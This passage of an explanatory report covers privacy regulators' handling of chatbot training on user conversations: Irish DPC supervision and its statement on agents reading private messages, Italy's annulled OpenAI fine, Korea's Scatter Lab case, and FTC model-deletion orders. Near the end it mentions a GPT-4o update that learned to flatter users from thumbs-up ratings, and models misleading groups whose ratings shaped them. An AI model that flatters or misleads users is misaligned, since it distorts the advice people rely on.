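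The change for sensitive data is larger. The Commission's text would allow some sensitive data to remain in a training set if the company had taken steps to avoid collecting it and removed what it found. If removal required disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to keep the data from appearing in the model's output. This would remove perhaps the most serious legal obstacle to training on chat logs, because even a good filter misses some health information.

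### Ireland's review of 180 AI products

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how the regulator supervised AI between 2021 and 2025. The regulator dealt with companies on roughly 180 products and services, often before launch. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X (Data Protection Commission announcement, 2026). Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI now accounts for a quarter of the regulator's contacts with companies, and generative AI for 79% of those AI contacts.

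Most of this work is advisory. Companies take part voluntarily, show the DPC their plans and risk assessments, and usually receive recommendations. This is separate from a formal inquiry, which can end in a fine. Early advice can prevent a breach that would be hard to undo once a model has been trained on the data. But outsiders see little of the process, and a recommendation does not establish a legal rule for other companies.

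The DPC's two main concerns were how companies use legitimate interest to justify training and how they inform people. Transparency problems featured in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). The DPC told companies that informing people afterwards does not replace informing them beforehand. It also criticised notices that are hard to find or that cover features a person does not use. Some companies had reasons to disclose little, such as to avoid helping criminals evade a fraud detector, but that reason would rarely apply to training a chatbot on conversations.

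Meta revised its plans after the EDPB's opinion and gave the Data Protection Commission (DPC) new documents before it began training on EU users' data in May 2025. The DPC then made further recommendations, according to its *DPC statement on Meta AI*. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to train on its members' data from November, and the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes a similar exchange of concerns and recommendations.

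In 2024, the DPC also brought an action in the Irish High Court over X's use of EU users' data to train Grok. X agreed to stop using the data and to delete the datasets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*.

### Private messages and AI agents

On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed that several companies had planned to train their models on people's private messages. The companies would have obtained the messages through AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and can connect to services such as email. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users and "not compliant with the GDPR". After discussions with the DPC, the companies committed not to train on the messages.

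If the woman in Dublin lets an agent search her email for letters from the hospital, it may also find messages from her brother about his illness. He agreed to share this with his sister, not with a technology company, and he probably does not know that the agent exists. She cannot consent on his behalf. The agent may also find her own health data. The DPC told the companies that they may not train on special category data such as this unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and several made commitments on this too. Discussions on this and other issues continue.

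The DPC's statement is unusually firm because it rejects a whole type of training, whereas regulators following the EDPB's framework would judge each case separately. The DPC can act on that view because it is the main EU regulator for the companies involved. However, the statement is not a formal decision, and no court has tested it. The DPC did not name the companies or products or publish the commitments, so users cannot tell whether their provider is bound by one. If a provider did breach its commitment, the tests available to outsiders would rarely reveal it.

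The statement also leaves open how the company would treat summaries of private messages. If an agent summarises the brother's email in a chat and the woman clicks thumbs-up, the chat now contains data from a private message. To keep its commitment, the company would presumably have to exclude the summary as well as the original email. It can do this reliably only if it records where each passage came from.

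The DPC did not object to all training on conversations. In the same statement, it reminded people of their right to opt out and encouraged them to study companies' policies, which would make little sense if it considered all such training unlawful. Ordinary chats therefore remain subject to the case-by-case test.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, tried to enforce the GDPR against ChatGPT earlier than most. On March 20, 2023, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante issued an emergency ban on ChatGPT at the end of that month. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, the regulator let ChatGPT return after OpenAI promised clearer information and a form that let people in the EU refuse training on their data.

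The Garante decided in November 2024 that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to inform them properly. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

Neither penalty remains in force. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it entirely on March 18, 2026. The court's full reasons, available in late May, concerned jurisdiction. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the Garante first acted, but it had one in Ireland by the time of the decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who explain that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with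 the GDPR because jurisdiction settled the case.

The judgment therefore neither confirms nor rejects the Garante's view that the training lacked a legal basis. The most useful result for users was the objection form, which came from the 2023 emergency action, not the fine.

### South Korea's Scatter Lab

South Korea had already dealt with a chatbot trained on private messages. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, ran apps that analysed people's KakaoTalk messages to estimate, for example, how much a partner liked them. It then used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 users, to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old woman. Iruda drew its replies from about 100 million real sentences. Scatter Lab had not properly removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the training data.

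The apps' terms mentioned the development of new services. In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission decided that this was not enough, because people who wanted an analysis of their relationship could not have expected their messages to be used in a chatbot. It fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, for this and other breaches, including collecting children's data without parental consent.

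Scatter Lab had withdrawn Iruda in January 2021, within weeks of its launch, and said it would discard the chatbot's database and model. It released a new version in 2022. In 2025, a Seoul court ordered the company to pay damages to some of the users who had sued. The case raised the same concern as the Irish statement more than five years earlier, since every relationship chat also contained the words of a partner who might never have used the app.

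### The American approach and deleted models

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it looks closely at what a company promised. In February 2024, it warned in *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning is not a new rule, but the FTC had brought cases over retroactive privacy changes since 2004. The warning applies less readily to a company that asks users in a visible pop-up and trains only on later conversations.

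In 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, indefinitely and of failing to honour parents' deletion requests in full. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, to delete certain data and inactive child accounts, and not to use data covered by deletion requests to improve its products. The settlement did not require Amazon to delete models already trained on the recordings.

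In other settlements, the FTC did require companies to delete models.

| Company | Data | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Users' photos, which it used to develop face recognition | Models and algorithms developed with users' photos or videos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Data from a children's weight-loss app, collected without proper parental consent | The data and any models or algorithms developed with it |
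| Ring, 2023 | Home security videos that employees and contractors had viewed | Certain videos and the models and algorithms derived from them |

The Ring case is the closest parallel to chatbot training because the company used customers' private recordings to train algorithms without their consent. These settlements require companies not only to delete the dataset but also to give up what they gained from training on it.

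None of the three involved a large language model. A company can replace a specialised face-recognition model much more easily than a chatbot that took months to train and has millions of users. A regulator applying the EDPB's proportionality test might therefore prefer retraining from an earlier checkpoint to deletion. Deleting a model would also not remove its influence on any later models that the company had trained on text it generated.

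### The feedback loop and the data that enters it

Regulators have mostly dealt with the first half of the feedback loop, in which a company collects conversations and trains on them. In 2023, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators began a joint investigation of OpenAI to examine consent, openness, access, accuracy and whether the company used data for appropriate purposes. Regulators can keep conversations out of training on these grounds, but examining them does not establish how the conversations that are used will change the model.

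OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows a harm that privacy rules may not prevent. The model could have learned the same flattery even if every user had given valid consent to training on thumbs-up ratings. Removing names would not have helped either, because the harm came from the pattern in what people liked. The GDPR no longer covers that pattern once nobody can link it to an individual.

Privacy protections can make some feedback loops worse. Suppose 40% of users prefer firm letters and 60% prefer mild ones. If half of the first group opts out of training but only a tenth of the second does, people who prefer firm letters make up 27% of the users whose choices are still used in training. In the earlier model with three drafts per request, a minority's style survives only if its share is above one third, so the opt-outs would make firm letters disappear when they would otherwise have survived.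 This gives the company a reason to check whose preferences are missing, though not a reason to deny people an opt-out.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, suggests that developers consider synthetic data in place of personal data. This protects the people in the original text, but training on a larger share of model-written text can contribute to model collapse. The draft also suggests recording the date of scraped data, which could help developers find human writing from before chatbots became common.

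The EDPB's 2024 opinion says that when a company relies on legitimate interest, regulators can weigh some harms from a model's behaviour, including inappropriate recommendations to vulnerable people and manipulative AI agents. A regulator could use the opinion to ask what a company's reward signal encourages, or whether ratings from a small group have taught the model to mislead that group. None of the regulators in these cases ordered a company to compare models trained with and without conversations, to mix in reference data, or to test whether repeated training had made its chatbot more flattering.
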